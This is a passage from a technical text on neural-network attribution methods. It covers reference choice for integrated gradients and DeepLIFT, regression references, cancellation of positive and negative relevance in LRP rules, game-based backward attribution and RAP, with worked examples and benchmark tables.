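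Ancona and colleagues also compared the methods on image and text networks, and found that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well and runs faster. The exception was an LSTM text network, which multiplies activations together. DeepLIFT's relevances are not guaranteed to add up to the difference in output in such a network.

### What each reference explains

The hand-worked network shows how much the reference can change a map. For class A, the input (1, 2, 0) and an all-zero reference, DeepLIFT gives the earlier map, (7, −2, 0). With the reference (1, 1, 1), the reference logit is 14, so the difference to explain is 5 − 14 = −9 and the map becomes (0, −1, −8). x₁ loses all its relevance because it has the same value in both inputs, and x₃ gets most of the relevance because its absence is now the main reason for the lower score.

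*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into two factors, the distance from the reference and the accumulated gradient. If the reference image is black, a black pixel's distance is zero, so its relevance is zero however strongly the network responds to it. This does little harm for white digits on a black background, but it makes the method unsuitable for explaining how a network recognizes a black cat.

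Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough because an image with a tiny adversarial change can also score zero for a class, and using it as the reference would make the attribution map partly reflect that change. They accept black images and noise, but note that black may show edges more cleanly.

A blurred copy of the photograph keeps its colours and large shapes, so a map computed against it shows what the fine detail adds to the output. A smooth patch of sky hardly differs from its blurred version and gets almost no relevance. With a black reference, black pixels get no relevance, and the same happens to pixels of average colour when the reference is an average image.

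Attribution against a noise reference does not always overlook the same input values, but a single noise sample adds its own randomness. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) therefore averages integrated gradients over many noise images. The paper's hypothesis is that more elaborate methods, which use image generators, benefit mainly from replacing the black reference with noise. For brain recordings, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses both an all-zero signal and noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The all-zero signal represents the absence of a signal, and the noise represents a signal of ordinary strength without its patterns over time.

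Users can also sample references from real data. *Expected gradients* averages the integrated-gradients maps for many samples, so its relevances add up to f(x) minus the average prediction for those samples. This differs from using the average sample as a single reference. In the one-ReLU network at x = 2, the references 0 and 2 give relevances of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but using the mean reference, 1, gives a relevance of 0. *FRInGe* (2026) cites particle-physics work in which an average over background events was more meaningful than a zero reference. Its own method defines the reference as a distribution of predicted probabilities, so users don't have to choose a reference input.

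*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three references on 500 ImageNet images using the ResNet18 network. The scores are for DiffID, where higher is better. The two variants of integrated gradients follow different paths from the reference to the image.

| Method | All-zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
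| Guided variant | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral variant | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the all-zero image with a blurred one nearly doubled the score of plain integrated gradients. With the blurred reference, the three methods scored within 0.026 of one another, which means much of the spectral variant's advantage depends on the default reference. With the average colour as the reference, the guided variant outperformed the spectral one. These scores can't show which reference is right, because each reference changes what the map is meant to explain, and perturbation tests also require a choice of replacement values.

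### Reference values in regression

A classifier at least has a natural comparison, the point where its decision changes. A regression model usually doesn't. Suppose a model predicts a house price from floor area in square metres and age in years:

price = 60,000 + 4,000 · area − 2,000 · age

Suppose a model predicts a value of 500,000 for a 20-year-old house of 120 m², and 450,000 for the average house, which is 25 years old and measures 110 m². The owner will probably want to know why the house is worth 50,000 more than average, rather than why it is worth more than a new house with no floor area.

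| Comparison | Area | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both inputs | 480,000 | −40,000 | 440,000 |
| The same map, scaled down | 54,545 | −4,545 | 50,000 |
| Average house | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 107.5 m², 20 years old | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 120 m², 45 years old | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The house's age lowers the price compared with zero but raises it compared with the average house, because this house is newer than average. Scaling the first map to the right total still leaves age with the wrong sign. The last two rows show that a reference price of 450,000 does not identify a single reference house, since many different houses have that price.

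Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, propose that the user should state a reference value ỹ as part of the question, and that the method should then explain

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can handle this with a new reference input at which f equals ỹ, or with an average over several such inputs. Another option is to keep the old reference and set negative values of g to zero. LRP needs more work because subtracting ỹ only changes the bias of the output neuron, which leaves the map unchanged except for the relevance that the bias absorbs.

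One remedy is to retrain a copy of the network to predict g. The other, *restructuring*, rewrites the last layers without changing their function. It chooses reference activations ã_j for the last hidden layer so that Σ_j ã_j w_j = ỹ. To find them, it lowers all activations by the same amount t, stopping each at zero, until the sum is right. What remains to be explained for each neuron is

a_j − ã_j = min(a_j, t)

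Large activations, which Letzgus and colleagues associate with coarse effects, therefore contribute at most t. Finally, the method rewrites each shifted ReLU as a combination of three ordinary ReLUs so that LRP can propagate relevance through it.

Their example is an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. The network computes the maximum with the same three ReLUs as in the earlier example about continuity, each weighted by ½. Their activations are 2,000 for the sum of the bids, 200 for the first bid minus the second, and 0 for the second minus the first. The z⁺-rule assigns the bidders 650 and 450, so both seem important. But if the seller would have kept the item for anything below 1,000, only the first bidder contributed to the gain of 100. Setting ỹ = 1,000 gives t = 100, which reduces the first two activations to 100 each. The z⁺-rule, with biases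 left out, then assigns 77.5 and 22.5. This raises the first bidder's share from 59% to 77.5%, still short of the intended 100%. Shapley values for the price above 1,000, with lower prices counted as zero, are 100 and 0.

Letzgus and colleagues compared the methods against these Shapley values on five small datasets with 4 to 13 inputs. Relative to scaling the LRP map, restructuring reduced the squared error by more than 22% and retraining by 17%. Subtracting the same amount from every input did far worse, in some cases many times worse than random relevances with the correct total. The improvements from restructuring and retraining are moderate, and calling them improvements assumes that Shapley values with this cut at zero are the right target.

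Researchers restructured a network that predicts age from photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, relevance covered all the facial features when the reference age was 10, but concentrated around the eyes when it was 80.

The researchers retrained a network that predicts the energy of molecules. With a reference of zero, the atoms received most of the relevance, and it was hard to tell strong bonds from weak ones. When the reference was the typical energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds, the double bonds stood out. But retraining also produced a different model. When they stretched one bond in a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. When the predictions differ like this, the retrained network's relevance map can't be taken as an explanation of the original network.

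The choice of reference value can greatly change which inputs appear relevant. Higgs and colleagues describe 2023 work by Mamalakis and colleagues on a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. When the input map was compared with 0 °C, relevance covered much of the tropics and subtropics. When it was compared with the 1850–1880 average, relevance highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans. When it was compared with 2025, which was only 0.3 °C warmer than the input year, all relevances were small.

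### How much disagreement comes from the reference

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution methods disagree mainly because they use different references. They sort the methods into four groups. In one of their simulations, an input X₂ with a mean of 2 adds its own value to the output. If a network has learned this perfectly, the groups give the following relevances to X₂ when its value is 2:

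| Reference | Methods | Relevance of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient and its smoothed version | 1 |
| Fixed by the method | Gradient × input, LRP | 2 with LRP-0 |
| One chosen input | DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | 2 for zero, 0 for the mean |
| Average over many inputs | Expected gradients, DeepSHAP | 0 |

DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over sampled references.

In their larger simulations, the output was a sum of separate effects of 12 inputs plus noise. They repeated each setting 200 times and measured how well each input's relevance correlated with its true effect across 1,000 test cases. When they first standardized the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, most methods agreed with the true effects and with one another, but plain gradients and the αβ-rule did not. Without standardization, methods with a zero reference did worse, especially for non-linear effects,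 and using the mean as the reference corrected that.

The study's design favours this conclusion. When effects simply add up, changing the reference shifts an input's relevance by the same constant in every test case, which doesn't affect a correlation. When inputs interact, changing the reference can do more than add a constant. For the function x₁x₂ at (2, 3), integrated gradients gives (3, 3) from the reference (0, 0) and (0, 6) from (2, 0). Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they left out interactions and correlated inputs.

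In their last test, Koenen and Wright used 20 inputs, only 10 of which affected the output, and checked whether those 10 had the largest absolute relevances in each test case. Plain gradients, which had failed to measure the effects, identified the right inputs almost perfectly when effects were linear or the inputs were categories. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with the mean as their only reference did noticeably worse. With that reference, an important input near its mean gets little relevance, so a low rank in one map doesn't show that the network ignores the input.

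### Testing references against known equations

The Lorenz-63 study by Higgs and colleagues goes beyond additive effects by using a system with known equations and three interacting variables. The network forecasts the state 0.25 time units ahead, with an R² of 0.9999. Gradient × input uses the all-zero state as its reference, but in the original coordinates the system never visits that state. Standardizing the inputs moves this implied reference to the mean state without anyone having chosen it, and the mean state may also be unrealistic.

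Higgs and colleagues built three benchmarks from the equations: the true derivative, the derivative times the state, and the derivative integrated along a path from a reference. Each group of methods came closest to its own benchmark. Leaving aside LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the sizes of the relevances correlated at 0.86–0.99 with the matching benchmark and at only 0.19–0.33 with a mismatched one. Agreement between signs differed less, at 0.90–1.00 for the matching benchmark and 0.65–0.76 for a mismatched one. This result is partly built in, because each benchmark is the method's own formula with the true derivative in place of the network's. It shows that the network's derivatives are roughly right, but it gives users no basis for choosing a reference.

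Less expectedly, the study's maps matched the physics best in the unstable region between the two wings of the system's butterfly-shaped path, even though the network's forecast errors were larger there than on the calm wings. Small errors barely grow on the wings, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong dependence on its inputs.

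## How positive and negative relevance cancel

Some of a neuron's inputs raise its value and others lower it, whatever reference point a method uses. LRP-0 lets these positive and negative contributions cancel, and the z⁺-rule ignores the negative ones. The αβ-rule keeps both but normalizes them separately.

### The αβ-rule

Write z_ij = a_i w_ij for the contribution of lower neuron i to upper neuron j, with z_ij⁺ = max(0, z_ij) and z_ij⁻ = min(0, z_ij). Without biases, the rule is

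R_i = Σ_j ( α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁻ ) · R_j

Neither fraction can be negative, because the second divides one negative number by another. Each fraction sums to one over neuron j's inputs, so neuron j passes down αR_j − βR_j in total. Conservation therefore requires α − β = 1. The usual settings are α = 1 with β = 0, which is the z⁺-rule, and α = 2 with β = 1.

Bach and colleagues originally put a plus sign in front of β and required α + β = 1, so today's β = 1 is β = −1 in their notation. They illustrated the formula with α = β = ½, which gives positive relevance even to inputs that lowered the neuron's value. They separated positive and negative contributions for stability, because under LRP-0 relevance can grow without limit when contributions nearly cancel. Under the αβ-rule, in today's notation, the absolute values of the relevance that neuron j passes down add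 up to at most (α + β)|R_j|, or 3|R_j| for α = 2 and β = 1.

If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is 0/0. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which describes backward attribution as a game, sets this fraction to zero. The neuron then passes down αR_j, which is twice its relevance when α = 2. In the hand-worked network from the first section, neither class A nor h₂ has any negative contributions. With α = 2, a starting relevance of 5 on A grows to a total of 10 at the hidden layer and 16 at the inputs, giving the map (12, 4, 0). Switching to α = 1 and β = 0 for such neurons keeps the total at 5 and gives the map (5, 0, 0).

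That repair introduces a jump at zero. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and a single negative contribution of −0.001. That contribution receives a relevance of −1, the same as a contribution of −3 would, but a contribution of zero receives nothing. Adding a stabilizer ε to each denominator removes the jump. With ε = 0.5, the contribution of −0.001 receives about −0.002. But the neuron then passes down nearly twice its relevance again, because the negative part offsets almost none of the positive part.

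### One neuron, three signs

In this example, three lower neurons have activations (4, 1, 3). Upper neuron A has weights (1, 1, −1) and relevance 1, and upper neuron B has weights (−1, −1, 2) and relevance 2. The contributions to A are (4, 1, −3), which sum to 2, and those to B are (−4, −1, 6), which sum to 1.

| Rule | From A | From B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 0.5, −1.5) | (−8, −2, 12) | (−6, −1.5, 10.5) |
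| α = 2, β = 1 | (1.6, 0.4, −1) | (−1.6, −0.4, 4) | (0, 0, 3) |
| z⁺-rule | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (0.8, 0.2, 2) |

Every rule conserves the total of 3, yet the relevance of the most active neuron is negative, zero or positive.

LRP-0 gives the most active neuron negative relevance because B's contributions nearly cancel. Dividing by their small sum turns B's relevance of 2 into shares of −8, −2 and 12, which are much larger in magnitude than the shares from A. The αβ-rule does not depend on how close B's sum is to zero. This neuron supplies 80% of A's positive contributions and 80% of B's negative ones. B has twice A's relevance, but α is twice β, so the neuron's two shares cancel exactly. The z⁺-rule leaves out the neuron's negative contribution to B.

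With β = α − 1, the relevance of the most active neuron is 1.6 − 0.8α, so it is exactly zero only at α = 2. At α = 3, it is −0.8.

### What a negative value means

Bach and colleagues wanted negative relevance to mean evidence against the class. In practice, its meaning depends on the rule and the starting signal.

Under LRP-0, in a ReLU network without biases, relevance equals activation × gradient. Negative relevance therefore means that slightly reducing the neuron's activation would raise the explained score. Suppose the score in the example is 0.5 times A's activation plus 2 times B's, which gives A and B their relevances of 1 and 2. Reducing the most active neuron's activation by 10% raises the score from 3 to 3.6, which matches 10% of the neuron's LRP-0 relevance of −6 in magnitude.

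Under the αβ-rule, a neuron has negative relevance when its β-weighted shares outweigh its α-weighted ones. Each share is a fraction of the total support for, or opposition to, a neuron in the layer above, so the shares don't measure how much the score would change.

A **contrastive start** introduces negative relevance at the output. If the layers below use the z⁺-rule, which ignores inhibition, a negative value means that an input received more relevance from the rival classes than from the target. If B in the example belonged to a rival and had relevance −2, the z⁺-rule would give (0.8, 0.2, −2). The third neuron's relevance would be negative because the neuron supports B, and its negative weight to A would have no effect.

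Under LRP-0 and the αβ-rule, two negative weights in a row produce positive relevance, so an input that inhibits an inhibitor counts as support. A negative starting value reverses the sign of every relevance score.

### Why the object turns into speckle

Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, showed how this cancellation affects a heatmap. For a photograph of a dog, they made one map from only the positive contributions and another from only the negative ones. Both highlighted the same parts of the dog. When they combined the two with α = 2 and β = 1, most of the relevance cancelled, leaving a speckle of positive and negative pixels side by side where one map was slightly stronger than the other.

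The two maps overlap because a neuron's shares of positive and negative relevance are both proportional to its activation. A strongly active neuron receives much of the positive relevance from the neurons it excites and much of the negative relevance from those it inhibits.

A simple model shows how large the speckle can be. Suppose N upper neurons each have relevance r, and every weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the lower activations sum to S, the positive and negative contributions to each upper neuron are each about S/2. A lower neuron with activation a then receives 2αra/S from each neuron it excites and −2βra/S from each neuron it inhibits. Its total relevance has

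mean = N r a (α − β) / S,  standard deviation = √N r a (α + β) / S

Since α − β = 1, the ratio of noise to signal is (α + β)/√N. This is 1/√N for the z⁺-rule and 3/√N for α = 2 and β = 1. With nine upper neurons, noise equals signal in the second setting. Noise and signal are both proportional to a, so the speckle is strongest where the network responds most. Trained weights are not random, so the exact ratio won't hold for a trained network, but the model explains why the speckle appears on the object and not on an inactive background.

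### Is the cancellation a mistake?

Nam and colleagues think a neuron that plays a major part in the activations above it should have high relevance, and their method ranks neurons by the size of their influence instead of its direction.

One can argue that cancelling opposing effects is correct. A neuron that adds as much to the score as it takes away has no net effect, and a map of evidence for and against a class should show that.

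Removing neurons from the example supports this reply for LRP-0. Removing the most active neuron shuts off A, which lowers the score by 1, but it also raises B from 1 to 5, which adds 8. The score rises from 3 to 10, so the neuron was lowering it by 7. LRP-0's −6 is close, and the z⁺-rule's 0.8 has the wrong sign. Removing the second neuron raises the score by 1.5, which matches LRP-0 exactly.

The reply doesn't work for the αβ-rule, which gave the most active neuron a relevance of zero even though removing that neuron changes the score by 7. The rule got zero by cancelling two percentages of different totals, and a different α would have given the neuron a nonzero relevance.

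LRP-0 is still not reliable in general. It gives the third neuron a relevance of 10.5, but removing that neuron lowers the score by only 0.5, because B shuts off while A rises. LRP-0 is exact for small changes but can be very inaccurate for large ones. In a deep network, its results for small changes are also noisy, so some speckle can be correct for each pixel and still show little about the object.

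Nam and colleagues are right, however, that the net value doesn't show a neuron's total influence. Under LRP-0, the most active neuron received 2 through A and −8 through B, so its net relevance is −6, while its total influence is 10. A neuron that received 8 and −8 would have a net relevance of zero, despite a total influence of 16.

### Drawing a signed map

Further cancellation can happen when software turns relevance into a picture. A colour image has three relevance values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and a heatmap needs one. If the three lower neurons in the example were the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, the usual ways of combining them would give:

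| Combination | LRP-0 | α = 2, β = 1 | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum after setting negative values to zero | 10.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 10.5 | 3 | 2 |

Summing relevance over a pixel's channels keeps the total but hides every difference between the three rules in this example. In a real image, the rules would still differ from pixel to pixel, because conservation fixes only the total over all pixels. A pixel with channel values of 5, −3 and −2 sums to zero, so it would look as blank as one the network ignored. The same cancellation happens in pictures of intermediate layers, for which Nam and colleagues sum the relevance of all channels at each position.

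Absolute values show where the network was sensitive to something, but they make evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it. When software sets negative values to zero, as in contrastive LRP, the result depends on whether it does so before or after summing the channels. For LRP-0, the result is 10.5 if it does so before summing and 3 if it does so after.

The usual way to set the colour scale is to divide relevance by its largest absolute value. This preserves the relative size of positive and negative relevance, but one extreme pixel can make the rest of the map look faint. Dividing each map by its own maximum also makes weak evidence look strong in an image that doesn't contain the class. Bach and colleagues therefore suggest using a single maximum for the whole set when comparing several images or image tiles.

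*Playing the Network Backward* scales its heatmaps differently. It divides positive and negative values separately, each by its own 99th percentile, and clips whatever exceeds that. This keeps concentrated maps legible but can exaggerate the weaker sign. For example, if positive values reach 10 and negative values reach only −0.1, both appear at full strength.

### Backward attribution as a two-player game

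None of these display choices can recover relevance that cancelled during the backward pass. *Playing the Network Backward* keeps positive and negative relevance separate until the last step. It builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, who proved that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game.

The paper's first game, the *Stopping Game*, starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time. One player has the turn at each neuron and chooses whether to stop or continue. If the player continues, chance selects an input neuron with a probability proportional to the absolute weight. A positive weight leaves the turn with the same player, and a negative weight passes it to the opponent. When the game reaches an input, a positive input value goes to the player whose turn it is. (A negative one goes to the opponent, and biases are paid out along the way.)

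Each player wants to finish ahead of the other. At any neuron, continuing gives the player an expected lead equal to the neuron's sum z_j, and stopping gives zero. The best strategy is therefore to continue exactly when z_j is positive, just as a ReLU passes on z_j only when it is positive.

To recover gradients, the method counts how often the game reaches each input on each player's turn. Each step multiplies a path's count by the sum of the absolute weights at that neuron, which cancels the division in the probabilities. Each path therefore contributes the product of its absolute weights. It ends on the starting player's turn if it has crossed an even number of negative weights, and on the opponent's turn if the number is odd. The gradient for each input is the starting player's count minus the opponent's.

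In the example, where the score is 0.5 times A plus 2 times B, the most active neuron has a count of 0.5 for the starting player, through A, and 2 for the opponent, through B. The difference is −1.5, its gradient. Multiplying the counts by the activations splits the score of 3 as follows:

| | Activation | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 4 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Second neuron | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
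| Third neuron | 3 | 12 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Total | | 14.5 | 11.5 | 3 |

The last column is the LRP-0 map. The two columns before it contain the information that the map loses.

The second game, the *Routing Game*, recovers the αβ-rule. At each active neuron, chance first selects either the positive or the negative contributions. If it selects the negative ones, the turn passes to the opponent. The player whose turn it is then chooses an input. The payoff for moving to input i is the logarithm of the size of its contribution, plus a bonus for spreading choices over several inputs. The *temperature*, τ, sets the size of that bonus. At τ = 1, the best strategy selects each input with a probability equal to its share of the contributions of that sign, which is the same fraction as in the αβ-rule. When the positive branch is weighted by α and the negative branch by β, subtracting the opponent's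 count from the starting player's gives the αβ map divided by the explained score. Letting the other player start reverses every sign.

For the most active neuron in the example, the two-player game splits the αβ-rule's zero into 1.6 for and 1.6 against. Setting β to zero removes the opponent and leaves the z⁺-rule, which earlier work had already described as a one-player random walk. The game also provides a derivation for the general αβ-rule. Deep Taylor decomposition had none, and the modified-gradient framework of Ancona and colleagues does not cover the rule. But as the paper acknowledges, a network does not determine which game describes it, so the derivation does not show that the αβ-rule is the right one. The final map also still subtracts one count from the other, so positive and negative relevance cancel there again.

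### What temperature and risk change

Changing the temperature changes the probability of moving to input i, which is proportional to

(a_i |w_ij|)^(1/τ)

among the contributions of the chosen sign. The positive contributions to A, 4 and 1, receive shares of 80% and 20% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 the shares are 94% and 6%, and at τ = 2 they are 67% and 33%. A low temperature thus concentrates relevance on the largest contributions. It doesn't necessarily reduce cancellation. The most active neuron in the example has the same share of A's positive contributions as of B's negative ones at every temperature, so with α = 2 its relevance stays at zero.

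The risk setting makes the players avoid neurons that are sensitive to noise. The method assumes some noise in the input and estimates the resulting mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's sum. Players judge the neuron by μ + λσ, where λ is zero or negative. A negative λ reduces or stops the relevance passing through an uncertain neuron. For transformers, a related setting reduces the weight of uncertain image patches. Neither setting has an exact counterpart among the older rules.

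*Playing the Network Backward* tested the games on VGG-16, on the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50, and on ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads images in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It used images from 50 ImageNet classes, with an exact outline of each object. It chose the settings for each method that located objects best on 50 images, then scored the methods on another 565. The localization score is the share of absolute relevance inside the outline. The removal score is the class's average logit over the first fifth of removals, as pixels are replaced with the image's mean in order of absolute relevance. A lower removal score is better.

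| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Localization (higher is better)** | | | |
| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1, τ = 1) | 0.619 | 0.693 | 0.509 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.711 |
| Best competing method | 0.613 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| **Removal (lower is better)** | | | |
| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1, τ = 1) | 9.49 | 4.71 | 6.97 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 9.64 | 4.70 | 7.48 |
| Best competing method | 8.61 | 4.53 | 6.43 |

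The tuned game located objects best on all three networks, although its lead on ResNet-50 was tiny. Other LRP variants did better in removal tests on all three networks, even when the game's settings were chosen for removal. Relevance that stays inside an object's outline is therefore not necessarily what matters most to the prediction.

Most of the improvement on ViT-B/16 came from the temperature. With the other settings fixed, localization fell from 0.723 at τ = 0.3 to 0.461 at τ = 1. Turning off the risk setting lowered the tuned score only from 0.711 to 0.671, and quintupling it lowered the score to 0.520. On the two convolutional networks, the best Routing Game settings for localization used no risk aversion. Risk aversion was more useful in the Stopping Game on VGG-16, where a risk-averse version gave the most stable maps of any method under added noise. Sharper maps were less stable,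 and on ViT-B/16 the largest relative change under noise was 0.17 for the untuned αβ-rule and 0.73 for the tuned game.

The search covered 672 settings of the Routing Game on ViT-B/16 but only 15 of LRP-γ, its closest competitor in localization. This imbalance could have favoured the game, but a second test makes that less of a concern. On 2,743 examples from the Pascal VOC photographs, the competing methods were retuned while the game kept its old settings, and it still led in localization, 0.459 to 0.413.

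These experiments provide little evidence about cancellation. Every run of the Routing Game used α = 2 and β = 1, so the results can't be compared with the same game without negative relevance. The scores also use absolute values, so a map that marked the whole object as evidence against its own class would get the same localization score as that map with its signs reversed. The removal test penalizes correct negative relevance, because deleting evidence against a class raises that class's logit.

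The paper also compares the paths, using a distance that is 0 when two networks produce the same distribution of paths and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. After randomizing most of the weights of ViT-B/16 but leaving some in its attention layers unchanged, the αβ map still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original, the highest of any method tested. But the distance between the paths was about as large as between two separately randomized networks. The calculation had changed almost completely, and much of that change did not appear in the map. However, the overlap between two distributions shrinks with every layer that differs, so in a deep network almost any large change pushes the distance close to 1.

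## Methods that redefine positive and negative relevance

Relative attributing propagation (RAP), which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids cancellation by changing what the signs of relevance mean. A neuron that strongly influenced the layer above gets positive relevance, whether it raised or lowered the activations there, and a neuron with weak influence gets negative relevance. Relative sectional propagation, attribution-guided factorization and Attribution Equilibrium all build on this idea.

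### Relative attributing propagation

RAP begins with a step that it applies only once, just below the output. If neuron i contributes c_i to the target's logit, it receives

R_i = |c_i| · Σ_i' c_i' / Σ_i' |c_i'|

Contributions of 3 and −2 therefore become relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, the same division that Bach and colleagues rejected in their counterexample. This division is intentional in RAP because the method is meant to track the sizes of the contributions.

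In every layer below, RAP passes relevance along positive and negative contributions alike. The positive contributions to neuron j share its full relevance, R_j. The negative ones share a smaller amount, ν_j, which depends on how much of the neuron's input was negative:

ν_j = R_j · Σ_i |z_ij⁻| / Σ_i |z_ij|

R̄_i = Σ_j ( (z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺) · R_j + (z_ij⁻ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁻) · ν_j )

Both fractions are positive, so inhibiting an important neuron earns positive relevance too. The lower layer now holds too much relevance, and the excess is the sum of all the ν_j. RAP removes it by subtracting the same amount from each of the Γ active neurons:

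R_i = R̄_i − (1/Γ) Σ_j ν_j

Inactive neurons stay at zero. For the last step, from the first layer to the pixels, Nam and colleagues use the bounded-input rule.

In the three-neuron example from the previous section, A has relevance 1 and receives contributions (4, 1, −3), while B has relevance 2 and receives contributions (−4, −1, 6). So ν is 1 × 3/8 = 0.375 for A and 2 × 5/11 ≈ 0.909 for B.

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Total |
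|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive contributions to A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative contributions to A | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Positive contributions to B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Negative contributions to B | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.909 |
| Equal subtraction | −0.428 | −0.428 | −0.428 | −1.284 |
| Relevance | 1.10 | −0.05 | 1.95 | 3 |

The first neuron has positive relevance, although removing it would raise the score from 3 to 10. The second neuron has negative relevance only because it is weak. If its activation rises from 1 to 1.2 while A and B keep their relevances, RAP gives it a positive relevance of 0.01. LRP-0 instead changes its relevance from −1.5 to −2.45, because the neuron now lowers the score more.

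RAP ranks the three neurons by their total influence. The absolute values of the shares that LRP-0 sends through A and B sum to 10, 2.5 and 13.5 for the three neurons, which is the same order as RAP's. The removal effects were 7, 1.5 and 0.5, which is a different order.

### Where the line between strong and weak falls

The model of random weights from the previous section also shows why RAP's maps look so clean. Under RAP, a lower neuron with activation a receives 2ra/S from each upper neuron it excites and ra/S from each one it inhibits. Both amounts are positive, so they add up instead of cancelling. After the subtraction, its average relevance is

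N r (1.5a − 0.5ā) / S

where ā is the mean activation of the active neurons. A neuron therefore turns negative when its activation is below a third of that mean. For a neuron of average activation, the random variation is half as large as under the z⁺-rule and a sixth as large as under the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1.

The threshold between positive and negative relevance depends on how much inhibition the layer contains. If no contribution is negative, every ν_j is zero, so nothing is subtracted and RAP becomes the z⁺-rule. Even the weakest active neuron then keeps its positive relevance. A blue patch of background in a RAP heatmap therefore means that the patch fell below a threshold set by the other neurons. This threshold can differ between layers and between images.

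### What the 2019 experiments measured

Nam and colleagues tested RAP mainly on whether its positive relevance matched the object. They turned each map into a region by keeping everything above a threshold, then compared it with the object's outline on 4,276 ImageNet photographs and 1,449 from Pascal VOC. The overlap score is the area that the region and the outline share, as a percentage of the area that either covers. They also divided the average positive relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. For VGG-16, the results were:

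| | Outside–inside ratio (lower is better) | Overlap, ImageNet | Overlap, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.341 | 62.2 | 55.6 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.474 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.524 | 50.9 | 46.9 |
| Gradient × input | 0.691 | 44.0 | 31.7 |

The threshold was zero for signed maps and the mean for maps without negative relevance. A threshold of zero suits RAP because RAP separates strong from weak influence at zero. On a speckled αβ map, the same threshold keeps only the positive values in the speckle.

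Another test zeroed the least relevant pixels, 100 at a time, up to 4,000 (about 8% of a typical image). The network's accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the other signed methods. The comparison is uneven because RAP gives its lowest values to the least influential pixels, which should be safe to remove, while the αβ-rule gives them to the pixels that most strongly oppose the prediction. Those pixels lie on the object, right next to the ones that most strongly support it. The test confirms that RAP's negative pixels matter little to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the αβ-rule got the direction of influence wrong.

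### Why different classes get the same map

RAP takes absolute values just below the output, which discards much of what distinguishes one class from another. In the hand-worked network, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, so class B has the logit h₁ + h₂ = 4. Suppose another class, D, has the logit h₂ − h₁ = 2, so that h₁ raises B's logit and lowers D's. RAP assigns the hidden neurons relevances of (1, 3) for B and (0.5, 1.5) for D. All later steps are linear in the relevance, so the two heatmaps are identical once the software rescales them.

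Researchers who worked on RAP have since acknowledged the problem. Nam, Choi and Lee (2020) write in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* that RAP does not distinguish between the predicted classes. Gur and Wolf, who also worked on RAP, call it class-agnostic in a paper with Ali, *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (2020), and the three show that its maps for two different objects in one picture are similar.

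### Two repairs from 2020

Relative sectional propagation determines the sign of relevance by comparing classes. It starts at the last convolutional layer, where it computes a map for the target class and for each *hostile* class, usually the other classes the network predicted. Each map multiplies the activations by the average gradient of their channel and keeps the positive values, as in Grad-CAM but without summing over the channels. Subtracting the hostile maps from the target's map leaves positive values where the target has more support and negative values where the hostile classes have more.

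Positive and negative relevance could still cancel again further down. In a photograph of a person and a dog, the dog's region may be negative overall when "person" is the target, although some channels there are positive. The method *purges* every value whose sign disagrees with the sum over channels at its position. For example, channel values of 3, −5 and 1 sum to −1, so only the −5 remains. The method then scales the positive values so that their total is twice that of the negative ones, and passes both down according to influence. In each layer, it then doubles all relevances and subtracts the original total in equal parts from the active neurons, which keeps the total constant and gives weak neurons negative relevance.

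Within the same map, negative relevance can thus mark either a rival object or background that had little influence on anything, and the map does not show which.

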